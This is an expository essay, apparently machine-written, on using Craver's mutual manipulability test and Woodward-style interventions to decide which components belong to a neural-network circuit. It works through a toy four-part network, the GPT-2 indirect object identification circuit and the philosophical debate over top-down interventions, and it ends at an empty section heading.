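# Constitutive relevance and mutual manipulability as tests of circuit membership

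## What it means for a component to belong to a circuit

In research on artificial neural networks, a circuit is the set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that together produce a given behaviour. Only some of a large network's components help it to, say, complete a sentence with the right name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do by their inner workings, look for those components and usually report them as a list of attention heads, neurons or connections. They use experiments to decide which components belong on the list.

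Philosophers of science have studied the same kind of decision in biology, where they call a part constitutively relevant to a behaviour when it belongs to the mechanism responsible for that behaviour. The best-known test is mutual manipulability, from Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Roughly, a part passes if one can change it by changing the whole and change the whole by changing it. The idea extends readily to neural networks. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe mechanistic interpretability, in a broad sense, as the search for mechanistic explanations of how such networks behave. Researchers look inside the networks because two systems can turn the same inputs into the same outputs by quite different means. Millière and Buckner (2024) therefore argue, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part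 II*, that behaviour alone is poor evidence about mechanism.

### Phenomenon, mechanism and constituent

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when something touches its head. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, uses this reflex as its main example because biologists know all of the worm's neurons and can follow the reflex from start to finish. Receptors on the head turn the touch into an electrical signal in the sensory neurons ALML and ALMR. Intervening networks of neurons pass the signal to the motor neurons VA and DA, and the muscles move the worm backwards. Chemical messengers such as glutamate carry the signal from cell to cell.

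The phenomenon is the behaviour to be explained, here the worm's backing up when touched. The mechanism consists of the entities inside the worm that produce this behaviour by interacting in an organised way. Its constituents are those entities and their activities, such as the ALML neuron and its firing, and the muscle cells and their contraction. Many parts of the worm play no role in this behaviour and so are not constituents of the mechanism.

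A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Craver and colleagues argue that there is no mechanism of the worm, or of its nervous system, only mechanisms for what the worm does. By the same reasoning, a language model has no circuit as a whole, only circuits for particular behaviours, and an attention head may belong to one but not another. To decide whether a component belongs to a circuit, we therefore have to specify the phenomenon first. For a network, the phenomenon is a regular relation between a class of inputs and a measured output. In the worm, the input is the tap and the output is the backward movement, and the mechanism's constituents lie between them.

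An earlier cause is easy to mistake for a constituent. In 1984, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished between etiological explanation, which describes what led up to an event, and constitutive explanation, which describes what happens within it. The worm's evolution and development explain why it has a touch reflex, but they are not going on inside the worm as it reverses. Similarly, training set the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what each component computes, but it ended before the network processed the sentence in question.

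A standing condition is something the behaviour needs but which does not change with the input. Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, the part of the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedalling would not move the bicycle. But pushing on the pedals does not alter the bracket, and altering the bracket's shape cannot drive the bicycle down a flat road. The worm has standing conditions too, because the chemical structure of its neurotransmitters stays the same whether or not anything touches its head. A standing condition may still be a constituent. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as part of the drive train, and regard its failure to react to the pedals as a limit of the usual experiments. Researchers have to decide whether to list such parts in a circuit, and state what they decided.

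A sterile effect, by contrast, changes with the input but has no influence on the output. Suppose a tap on the worm's head also activated a cell with no route to the muscles. An experimenter recording from that cell would see it fire at every tap, just before every reversal, and might well mistake it for part of the circuit. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter list it among the uncontroversial features of constitution that a part is not a constituent if it makes no difference to the behaviour of the whole under any circumstances.

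In neural networks, it is easy to mistake information that is present for information the network uses, because so much is present. Researchers often train a separate classifier, called a probe, to read some feature of the input from a network's internal values. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Similarly, a probe's success doesn't show whether later parts of the network use the information it found.

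### A network with four components

A very small network contains all of these cases and allows one to calculate every result by hand. Its input x is either 0 or 1. It has four components, A, B, C and S, and one output, Y:

A = x, B = x, C = x, S = 1

Y = S × max(A, B)

With x = 1, the output is 1 × max(1, 1) = 1. With x = 0, it is 1 × max(0, 0) = 0. The phenomenon is that the output copies the input.

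| Component | Changes with x? | Can it influence Y? | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes, when B is 0 and S is 1 | a component with a backup |
| B | yes | yes, when A is 0 and S is 1 | a component with a backup |
| C | yes | no | a sterile effect |
| S | no | yes, when A or B is 1 | a standing condition |

A and B back each other up. When x is 1, holding A at 0 leaves the output at 1 × max(0, 1) = 1, but holding both at 0 makes it 0. Human kidneys work the same way, since each can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone. C follows the input but does not occur in the formula for Y. S never varies with the input, yet setting it to 0 makes the output 0 for every input.

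On zeros and ones, taking the maximum is the same as the logical operation OR. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) use a similar toy model in *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which two identical circuits run side by side and an OR combines their results. They add that training is unlikely to produce perfectly duplicate modules, though redundancy becomes more likely when one looks only at a narrow part of what a model learned to do. The four-part network is cleaner than any network a researcher will meet, but it is useful because we know the right answer for A, B and C before testing, so a different answer reveals a weakness in the test.

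### Ideal interventions

In normal runs A, B and C have the same value on every input, so recording them cannot tell them apart, and one has to change something. But not every change is informative, as two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* show. In the first, atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. If an experimenter watches the pressure and moves the barometer's needle to match it, the needle's position will still correlate with storms, although the needle doesn't cause them. In the second, a doctor gives patients a drug that has no effect of its own, and they recover better through the placebo effect, which bypasses the drug.

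James Woodward's theory of causation, published in 2003, excludes such cases by means of the ideal intervention. Let X be the variable one changes, Y the outcome one measures, and I whatever does the changing. I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X. In symbols, I → X.
2. I acts as a switch that cuts X off from its other causes. For some value i, if I = i, then X takes a value that depends on i alone, whatever the other causes of X are doing.
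3. I has no way of reaching Y except through X. Every directed path I → … → Y contains X.
4. I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y along a path without X. If Z is such a cause, then P(Z | I) = P(Z).

An intervention is then the event of I taking a value i that makes X take some value x.

Component C shows why these conditions are needed. Suppose a program overwrites C with the result of a coin toss on every run. The program changes nothing else, and the coin has no connection with the input. The output Y still copies x however the coin falls, so C has no influence on Y. Now suppose the program instead sets C to 1 when x is 1 and to 0 when x is 0. Y then matches C perfectly, but only because the program's choice is correlated with x, and so with A and B, the real causes of Y. This violates condition 4, as in the barometer example. Switching x itself from 1 to 0 also changes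 both C and Y, but the change reaches Y through A and B, which violates condition 3.

Woodward uses interventions to define causes. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of its values, while the other variables in the set stay fixed at some value. The words "at some value" matter for components with backups. When S is 1 and B is fixed at 1, changing A from 0 to 1 makes no difference, since Y is 1 either way. When B is fixed at 0, the same change takes Y from 0 to 1. A is a direct cause of Y because it only has to make a difference at one setting of B. C is not a direct cause, because changing it makes no difference to Y at any setting of the other variables.

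The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a simpler notion of intervention, which suits work on networks particularly well. He treats a causal system as a list of equations, one for each variable. To intervene on X, written do(X = x₀), is to replace its equation with X = x₀ and leave every other equation unchanged. In the four-part network, do(A = 0) means replacing A = x with A = 0 and calculating the rest as before. The effect of a change in X is the difference between two such calculations, and it has to be stated for particular circumstances. With x = 1, the output under do(A = 1) minus the output under do(A = 0) is 1 − 1 = 0. If B is also held at 0, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1.

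The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every one of these definitions uses causal notions, so none of them reduces causation to anything simpler. It argues that this circularity is harmless, because testing whether X causes Y requires knowing something about other causal relations, such as whether I affects Y by a route that bypasses X, but not about the relation under test. A biologist has to argue for such background knowledge case by case, while a researcher studying a network can read most of it off the program and can replace an equation by overwriting a number.

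### The components of a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which starts as a code for the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer of the model reads this vector and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. If r is the stream on entering layer i, then it leaves the layer as

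r + (the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads) + (the output of its MLP layer).

An attention head carries information from one position to another. For each token, it computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and writes the weighted sum of the values into the stream. An earlier component can therefore influence a head by changing where it attends, through the queries and keys, or what it copies from there, through the values. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer is a small network of neurons that transforms the stream at each position separately.

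After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The calculation from input to logits is called a forward pass.

One can draw a forward pass as a graph. The variables are the outputs of heads, MLP layers or single neurons. Each has an equation that computes it from earlier variables, and arrows run from the earlier variables to the later ones. The graph has the same form as the four-part network, but with far more variables, whose values are vectors instead of zeros and ones. Since every component reads a running total, it can in principle receive something from every earlier component that wrote to the same stream. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Their components are whole attention heads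 at particular token positions. Others prefer a finer grain, and earlier work on circuits used features, which are directions in a network's activation space that stand for something recognisable. The choice of grain comes before any test of membership because it determines which components can be tested.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The most thoroughly studied circuit in a language model is the one that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The circuit performs indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". The name of the subject, John, appears twice, while the name of the indirect object, Mary, has appeared only once. One can therefore solve the task by collecting the names, discarding any that appears twice, and giving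 the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject, which is positive when the model favours the right name. Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, and the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since other words can also follow, and the logit difference leaves these out. The phenomenon, as measured, is therefore the model's preference for one name over the other, not its tendency to produce a name at all.

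The circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John" in the example sentence, Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads there produce the same signal by attending to the token just after the first "John", where Previous Token Heads have left information about the name. At the end of the sentence, four S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for "subject" and is unrelated to the component S above) pick up the signal from the second "John" and write it into the queries of the three Name Mover Heads, which attend to names and copy them. The S-Inhibition Heads cause the Name Mover Heads to attend mostly to "Mary" and so raise the logit for "Mary".

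Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads work by redirecting the attention of other heads, though later summaries tend to blur this, as if the heads lowered the wrong name's logit directly. The heads use two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals pointed the wrong way. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal, so position evidently counts for more than the name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, which means the model now preferred "John" about as firmly as it had preferred "Mary".

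The remaining two classes are hard to fit into any simple idea of membership. Two Negative Name Mover Heads push the model's output away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. They include them in the circuit, so a component can belong without helping to produce the right answer. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads do not normally move the name to the output but take over when the experimenter disables the regular ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. This hypothesis is about how the backups arose and would not by itself settle whether they belong to the circuit.

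The list of 26 heads includes no MLP layers because Wang and colleagues chose to concentrate on attention heads. In early trials, the model still performed well when they knocked out any one MLP layer after the first, but it could not do the task when they knocked out all of those layers together. The list therefore shows only which heads carry out the task while the rest of the network runs as usual. Some of what the MLP layers contribute may be a standing condition for the task, and some may be part of carrying it out, a question Wang and colleagues left open.

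GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and researchers no longer study it for its abilities. They keep returning to the task as a test bed because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit to compare with. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives these reasons for choosing the task, and adds that the model gets some prompts wrong. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%, well below the 99.3% above. The most likely explanation is that it counts an answer as correct only if the right name scores higher than every other token, not just the other name. If so, the two figures describe different phenomena in the same model.

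The circuit's fame makes it a less reliable test bed, because an AI system that returns the published list of heads may have learned the list from its training data instead of finding the heads by experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, describes the circuit and names several of its head classes, but credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of to Wang and colleagues, who worked at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

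## Craver's mutual manipulability test

Craver published the test in 2007, in a journal article and in *Explaining the Brain*. It applies to a whole that does something and a part that does something inside it. He writes ψ for the activity of the whole, such as the worm's backing up, and φ for the activity of the part, such as the firing of the ALML neuron. As Craver and colleagues restate the test, φ is constitutively relevant to ψ if three conditions hold:

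1. The thing that does φ is a part of the thing that does ψ.
2. Some change to φ changes ψ.
3. Some change to ψ changes φ.

The changes must produce their effects "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". An effect that appears only in a half-frozen worm is irrelevant to explaining how a healthy one reverses.

Craver uses Woodward's ideal interventions to make conditions 2 and 3 exact:

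CR1 (bottom-up): if an ideal intervention sets φ to φ₁, then ψ = f(φ₁).

CR2 (top-down): if an ideal intervention sets ψ to ψ₁, then φ = g(ψ₁).

Here f and g are functions that give the value of one activity for each value of the other. Condition 2 requires f to differ for at least two values of φ, because if f(0) = f(1), switching φ between 0 and 1 changes nothing. Condition 3 requires the same of g. A part can therefore pass CR1 even if most changes to it have no effect.

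CR2 is the more problematic condition. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nobody can intervene ideally on a whole with respect to its own parts, and Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, agrees. But Craver's book also describes a less demanding way to intervene on the whole, which is to provide the conditions under which it normally does what it does. For a network, this means choosing the input, and CR2 then requires the component's value to differ between inputs.

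### The experiments behind the formulas

Craver modelled the test on three kinds of experiment that neuroscientists already used: they inhibit a part, stimulate a part, or activate the whole.

Craver's example of inhibition in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (2002) comes from research on the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Many synapses there carry a protein called the NMDA receptor. When glutamate binds to the receptor, a pore opens in the receiving cell, but magnesium ions block the pore unless that cell is already active. If it is, calcium flows in and starts a chain of reactions that strengthens the synapse. Many neuroscientists think that animals form memories in this way. In 1996, researchers at MIT, Columbia and Caltech deleted a gene for the receptor in only one region of the hippocampus in mice, and the mice had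 difficulty learning. Lesions, receptor-blocking drugs and magnetic stimulation through the skull can also inhibit a component, according to *Taxonomies of Experiment II* (2009), a summary of Craver's classification.

In a stimulation experiment, the researcher excites the part and observes how the whole behaves. The standard technique is microstimulation, which delivers a small current through an electrode. In the worm, a researcher would apply a current to the ALML neuron and see whether the animal backs up without being touched. Inhibition tests whether the behaviour needs the part, while stimulation tests whether exciting the part can produce the behaviour. A positive result from either experiment is enough for CR1.

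Activation experiments run in the opposite direction. In the early 1970s, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky put rats in a maze and recorded from neurons in the hippocampus. Some neurons, later called place cells, fired in bursts whenever the rat entered a particular place while facing a particular direction. Later experimenters recorded from 70 to 150 cells at once and could predict the rat's path from the recordings. Craver warns that even this result is far from establishing that the hippocampus contributes to navigation, because a common cause could produce both the firing and the navigating. Brain scans taken during a mental task have the same weakness.

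These experiments all have simple counterparts in a network. A researcher can set a component's activation to zero, set it to the value it would have on another input, or run the model on a chosen input and record what the component does. Craver's book also mentions a fourth experiment, suppressing the behaviour of the whole and observing the parts, but sets it aside because neuroscientists rarely do it. It is easy in a network, where one only has to supply an input that does not elicit the behaviour.

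### Blood flow and the beating heart

Craver requires both directions because each excludes parts that the other would admit. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote his example of blood flow. When someone performs a mental task, scanners detect increased blood flow in the brain, so blood flow passes CR2. But preventing the increase would not prevent the person from doing the task, so it fails CR1. Craver concludes that the increase is a sterile effect and not a component of the mechanism.

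The heart gets the opposite results on the two tests. In a word-stem completion task, people see a list of words and later complete the beginnings of those words. Changing a person's heart rate drastically enough will change how well they do, so the heart passes CR1. But completing word stems does not normally change the heart rate, so the heart fails CR2. Craver therefore counts it as a background condition and excludes it from the mechanism.

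Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, doubts that CR2 is needed to exclude the heart. In his view, the heart looks irrelevant only because Craver has already assumed that the mechanism is a cognitive one. If we wanted to know why a person can complete word stems rather than having no cognitive abilities at all, the heart would seem to belong to the mechanism. Schindler infers that what we choose to explain determines what counts as the mechanism, and that CR2 is therefore redundant.

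Schindler is right that the choice of inputs matters. Suppose a component of a language model has one constant value on English text and another on French. It would fail CR2 for the indirect object task, because Wang and colleagues used only English sentences, but it would pass if the inputs included French ones. This doesn't make CR2 redundant, because after choosing the inputs, we can only find out which components vary across them by recording the components' values. In a passage that Schindler quotes, Craver similarly says that once we have specified the phenomenon, it is an objective matter which manipulations make a difference to it.

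### Whether the phenomenon also explains the mechanism

Schindler's main objection is that the test does not capture the asymmetry of explanation. The firing of the worm's neurons explains why it reverses, but not the other way around. Yet CR1 and CR2 mirror each other, and Craver wrote that all constitutive dependency relationships run in both directions. If constitution is only mutual manipulability, it is unclear why the mechanism should explain the phenomenon without the phenomenon also explaining the mechanism. When Schindler raised this by email, Craver was willing to accept that phenomena might explain mechanisms too.

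This is a serious consequence, and Schindler looks for ways to avoid it. One is to argue that symmetrical relations can support one-way explanations. For example, the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas obey the law PV = RT. With the volume fixed, a change in temperature explains a change in pressure in one experiment, and a change in pressure explains a change in temperature in another. Schindler accepts this for parts that affect one another, but he does not think it helps with a part and a whole, because the phenomenon would not explain its mechanism even if CR2 held.

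A better reply is that the ALML neuron is part of the worm, but the worm is not part of the neuron. Schindler answers that Craver cannot consistently say both that constitution is symmetrical and that it is a relation of part to whole. This is a fair criticism of what Craver wrote about the test, but it doesn't undermine the test. Conditions 2 and 3 together are symmetrical, but condition 1 becomes false if we swap φ and ψ, so a relation that requires all three is asymmetrical. Craver only has to withdraw the remark that constitution as a whole is symmetrical.

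Craver can also treat the test purely as a way of gathering evidence. Schindler concedes that being able to test a connection from both ends does not make it symmetrical, but he finds many passages in which Craver seems to be defining constitution and not just detecting it. Craver and colleagues have since replaced the test with matched interlevel experiments, and they insist that Craver offered the original test only as a way to get evidence of constitution. Schindler would rather drop the top-down half of the test. He also rejects the philosopher Bert Leuridan's proposal that parts and wholes cause each other, because mutual causation would be just as symmetrical.

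### What a mixed result proves

If the test is a matter of evidence, we need to know what each result is evidence for. A part can pass or fail each half of the test, so there are four possible results. The two sides agree that a part that passes both halves is relevant and that a part that fails both is irrelevant, but they disagree about parts that pass only one.

Craver and colleagues defend what one might call the weak reading. With "CR1" short for "the part passes CR1", and likewise for CR2, it consists of two rules:

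(CR1 and CR2) → relevant

(not CR1 and not CR2) → irrelevant

Neither rule covers a mixed result, so the part's status remains undecided. Baumgartner, Gebharter and Casini defend a strong reading, which replaces the second rule:

(CR1 and CR2) → relevant

not (CR1 and CR2) → irrelevant

On this reading, a part is relevant if and only if it passes both halves, and a single failure excludes it.

Craver's wording favours the weak reading. Craver and colleagues point out that the book repeatedly calls the test a sufficient condition, states it with "if" and not "only if", and gives counterexamples to the claim that every component must pass. The book's rule for irrelevance also requires both manipulations to fail. Baumgartner and Casini reply that a sufficient condition for relevance and a sufficient condition for irrelevance together give a necessary and sufficient condition. This argument does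 not work for Craver's passage, which makes passing both halves of the test sufficient for relevance and passing at least one half necessary. Passing only one half therefore leaves relevance undecided.

Craver's use of the test gives Baumgartner and Casini a much better argument. Blood flow passes CR2 but fails CR1, while the heart passes CR1 but fails CR2. Craver excludes both, but the weak reading does not justify excluding anything with a mixed result. They add that he wants a good explanation to describe all and only the relevant components, and checking the "only" requires some ground for calling a part irrelevant. Craver therefore seems to have relied on the strong version of the test, although he stated the weak one.

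The difference matters for the components a researcher leaves out of a published circuit, because readers may well assume that these are irrelevant. On the weak reading, a researcher can call a component irrelevant only if it fails both halves of the test, and few components in a transformer will. Attention heads and MLP layers compute their outputs from a residual stream that changes with the text, so nearly all of them vary at least slightly with the input and pass CR2. The researcher therefore couldn't exclude a head that passes CR2, even if it had no effect on the behaviour.

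On the strong reading, one failure is enough to count a component as irrelevant, but that failure is hard to establish. CR1 requires only that *some* change to the component make a difference, so a single ablation without effect does not show that the component fails. One would have to argue that no other change would have made a difference on any relevant input. An untested component has not been shown to fail, so the absence of MLP layers from Wang and colleagues' list of heads does not show that those layers are irrelevant on either reading.

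### The verdicts on A, B, C and S

In the four-part network, Y = S × max(A, B). A, B, C and S are all parts of the network, so they all meet condition 1. When x switches from 0 to 1, A, B and C change from 0 to 1 and pass CR2, while S stays at 1 and fails.

For CR1, set one component at a time and let the others follow their usual equations. The results for A depend on the input:

x = 0: Y = 1 × max(A, 0) = A, so f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1

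x = 1: Y = 1 × max(A, 1) = 1, so f(0) = f(1) = 1

A passes because switching it on when x is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. B passes by the same calculation. S passes because Y = S × 1 when x is 1, so switching S off changes the output from 1 to 0. C fails because no change to it can affect Y.

| Component | Effect of inhibiting it | Effect of stimulating it | CR1 | CR2 | Weak reading | Strong reading |
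|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Y goes from 0 to 1 when x = 0 | pass | pass | relevant | relevant |
| B | none | Y goes from 0 to 1 when x = 0 | pass | pass | relevant | relevant |
| C | none | none | fail | pass | undecided | irrelevant |
| S | Y goes from 1 to 0 when x = 1 | none, as it is already 1 | pass | fail | undecided | irrelevant |

The test gives the right verdicts on A and B only because CR1 allows stimulation as well as inhibition. Inhibiting either one alone has no effect on the output, because the other takes over when x is 1 and the output is already 0 when x is 0. A researcher who only inhibited components would therefore not reach these verdicts. If the researcher took the lack of effect for a failure of CR1, the strong reading would exclude both A and B, although the output can never be 1 without at least one of them.

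Neither reading handles C and S well. The strong reading treats them alike, even though C cannot affect the output and S can stop the network from copying its input. The weak reading leaves even C undecided. It does not exclude any component of this network, and would exclude only a completely idle one, such as a fifth component D = 0 that does not appear in the formula for Y.

It makes more sense to treat the two kinds of mixed result differently. If no change to a component affects the behaviour on any relevant input, the component is not part of the circuit, even if it varies with the input, because a constituent must be able to make some difference to the whole. A component that fails only CR2 is a harder case, and Craver has not treated such cases consistently. Baumgartner and Casini observe that he excluded the beating heart in 2007, but that in 2021 he and his co-authors counted the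 bicycle's bottom bracket as a constituent, although it also fails CR2. A researcher can reasonably list such components separately as standing conditions. In the four-part network, A and B would then belong to the circuit, C would not, and S would be listed as a standing condition.

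## Why a whole cannot be changed separately from its parts

Baumgartner and Gebharter object to CR2, the top-down half of Craver's test, because they think nobody can make an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its own parts. If they are right, the test as Craver wrote it cannot identify any constituent. Several later proposals are attempts to avoid one of the steps in this argument.

### The Mimosa and four premises

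A Mimosa plant folds its leaves when something touches them. Cells in the pulvini, the swollen joints at the base of the leaves, suddenly release potassium ions. The water pressure inside the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Let ψ be the plant's movement, and let φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ be the ion release, the pressure drop and the tissue collapse. Each φ causes the next, and together they make up ψ.

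Baumgartner and Gebharter describe constitution by four premises:

1. Supervenience: ψ cannot change unless at least one of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ changes.
2. Parthood: each φ is a part of ψ in space and time.
3. Non-redundancy: a part that makes no difference to ψ under any circumstances is not a constituent.
4. Non-causality: ψ and its constituents do not depend on each other causally.

Supervenience runs in one direction only. A few cells could lose pressure without the leaf moving, but the leaf cannot move differently unless at least one cell does too. Baumgartner and Gebharter regard the first three premises as uncontroversial. Non-causality is the majority view, which Craver and William Bechtel defended in 2007 on the grounds that a cause is separate from its effect and comes before it. A part is not separate from its whole, and the tissue collapses while the plant is moving. To support the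 requirement of separateness, Craver and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis, who rejected the idea that speaking a whole sentence causes one to speak its first half.

### The three possible structures

Suppose an experimenter touches the plant, and call the touch I. For φ₁ to pass CR2, I has to be an ideal intervention on ψ, and φ₁ has to change when I changes ψ. The touch certainly causes ψ. By supervenience, some φ changes whenever ψ does, and on Woodward's theory the touch must then be a cause of that φ as well. Suppose it is φ₁. There are three ways to draw the arrows:

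| Structure | What it means for the plant | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| I → ψ → φ₁ | The touch causes the movement, and the movement causes the release of ions | A whole would cause its own part, which premise 4 forbids |
| I → φ₁ → ψ | The touch causes the release of ions, and the release causes the movement | A part would cause its own whole, which premise 4 also forbids |
| ψ ← I → φ₁ | The touch causes the movement and the release by separate paths | I reaches φ₁ by a path that bypasses ψ, so I is not an ideal intervention on ψ |

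The structure I → φ₁ → ψ is wrong because ψ includes φ₁, the release of the ions. If the release caused all of ψ, it would have to cause itself. It causes only the rest of the process, φ₂ and φ₃.

The touch might instead change ψ through φ₂ or φ₃ and leave φ₁ unchanged. Then *I* may well be an ideal intervention on ψ with respect to φ₁, but CR2 is still not satisfied because φ₁ does not change. The same reasoning applies to every other part and every other cause of the movement, and it does not depend on the example being a plant.

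The proof uses only supervenience, non-causality and Woodward's definitions. Its consequences depend on how one reads the test. On the strong reading, a part must pass both halves to be relevant, so nothing is a constituent of anything, which is how Baumgartner and Gebharter state their conclusion. On the weak reading, passing both halves is sufficient but not necessary, so there may be constituents, but the test never establishes that anything is relevant because no part ever passes both. This result is less absurd than the first but no more useful to an experimenter.

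One solution is to give up non-causality, as Leuridan did in 2012. The structures I → ψ → φ₁ and I → φ₁ → ψ then become possible, and a part can pass both halves of the test. But if it does, the part and the whole cause each other, so the plant and its own cells would form causal loops in which influence passes back and forth instantly. Most philosophers who write about mechanisms reject this. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore argue that Craver's test, combined with Woodward's original theory, forces a choice between denying that there are constituents and treating constitution as a form of causation.

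### Can one reject a step of the argument?

Rejecting supervenience does not help. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, finds a similar conflict between Woodward's theory, Craver's test and the many arguments that parts and wholes cannot cause each other. In Craver and colleagues' restatement, it takes four claims:

- φ is a part of ψ.
- CR2 requires an intervention on ψ with respect to φ.
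- If an ideal intervention on X changes Y, then X is a cause of Y.
- Parts and wholes do not cause each other.

These claims, none of which mentions supervenience, contradict one another if φ passes CR2. Romero regards the conflict as only apparent because he thinks the interventions in such experiments are not ideal and so do not show that a whole causes its part.

A different objection is that scientists change wholes by changing parts, and parts by changing wholes, all the time. Piccinini (2017), in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, concludes that an argument that calls this impossible must contain a mistake, which he locates in the list of three structures. When someone pushes a cart full of groceries, the groceries move because they are part of the loaded cart, and no separate causal path runs from the hand to the groceries. A correct diagram has a causal arrow from the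 hand to the loaded cart and a link of constitution from the loaded cart to the groceries.

Baumgartner replied in the discussion under Piccinini's post that causal models distinguish paths by their variables. If ψ and φ are different variables, the paths to them from I are different too. If they are the same variable, the problem disappears, but then constitution is just identity. Beate Krickel, also in the discussion, thought that the number of paths hardly matters, because the argument needs only an intervention that necessarily changes two variables at once when neither causes the other. This seems right, and Piccinini's diagram has the same feature, since pushing the loaded cart changes the cart and the groceries together.

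Piccinini is still right that the experiments are possible, and nobody in the dispute needs to deny it. In the same discussion, Romero wrote that he objects only to describing them as ideal interventions on the whole and wants to keep the idea of mutual manipulability.

### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it affects the outcome by more than one causal path. The term comes from work on causal inference, and Baumgartner and Gebharter take their definition from a 2005 paper by Richard Scheines. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel gives the example of hitting a moving car with a huge hammer. The blow stops the car and destroys the windshield, but the windshield plays no part in making the car go. A more careful experimenter could do either one without the other.

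Even a careful experimenter cannot change the Mimosa's movement without changing something its cells do. Craver and colleagues therefore distinguish this case from ordinary fat-handedness, which is a problem because the intervention changes two variables and either could be responsible for the outcome on its own. A whole and its part are not independent causes in this way, because changing one necessarily changes the other. Craver and colleagues call this metaphysically necessary fat-handedness and consider the shared name misleading.

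The distinction is useful because it explains why touching a Mimosa doesn't ruin the experiment. But an experimenter must already know that the ions are a constituent to apply it. An experimenter who doesn't know this sees a single action followed by two changes in both cases.

### Woodward's exemption and the missing evidence

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, revised his theory for cases in which some variables supervene on others. Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct the revision as two exemptions:

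- An intervention on X may reach Y by a path that bypasses X, provided that the path goes through a variable tied to X by supervenience.
- In testing whether X causes Y, one need not hold fixed the variables tied to X or Y by supervenience.

The touch now counts as an intervention on the plant's movement even though it also releases the ions, so φ₁ can pass CR2. But the same result also satisfies the revised definition of causation. If ψ and φ₁ pass both halves of the test, the theory implies that they cause each other, which contradicts non-causality.

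Baumgartner and Gebharter remove this contradiction by adding a condition about time: X causes Y only if some possible intervention changes X at one time and Y at a later time. They argue that changes in a whole always overlap in time with changes in its parts, so ψ and φ₁ cannot meet this condition. The test, the theory of causation and the claim that constitution is not causal are then consistent.

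But passing the test no longer provides evidence of constitution, because every intervention that satisfies it, in either direction, is now a common cause of ψ and φ₁. In one model of the Mimosa, the touch causes both the movement and the release of ions, and the release partly constitutes the movement. In another, the touch causes both, but they are not otherwise related. The two models predict the same correlations under all these interventions, so the correlations cannot be evidence for one model over the other.

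One might reply that the second model should not have been considered. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) proposes that an intervention on an upper-level variable changes the variable and its lower-level realizer at the same time, in mutually consistent ways. He rejects the demand that the intervention leave the realizers unchanged, which would make upper-level variables causally inert. If he is right, it is a mistake to draw the plant's movement and the activity that realizes it as separate effects of a common cause.

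This is a sensible way to think about a whole whose parts we already know, but it does not help us find those parts. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel make this point about Woodward's earlier revision in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*. The exemption applies to the ions only if the movement supervenes on them, and it supervenes on them only if they are among its constituents. An experimenter would therefore have to establish whether the ions belong to the mechanism before deciding whether the experiment could legitimately test this.

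### The fat-handedness criterion

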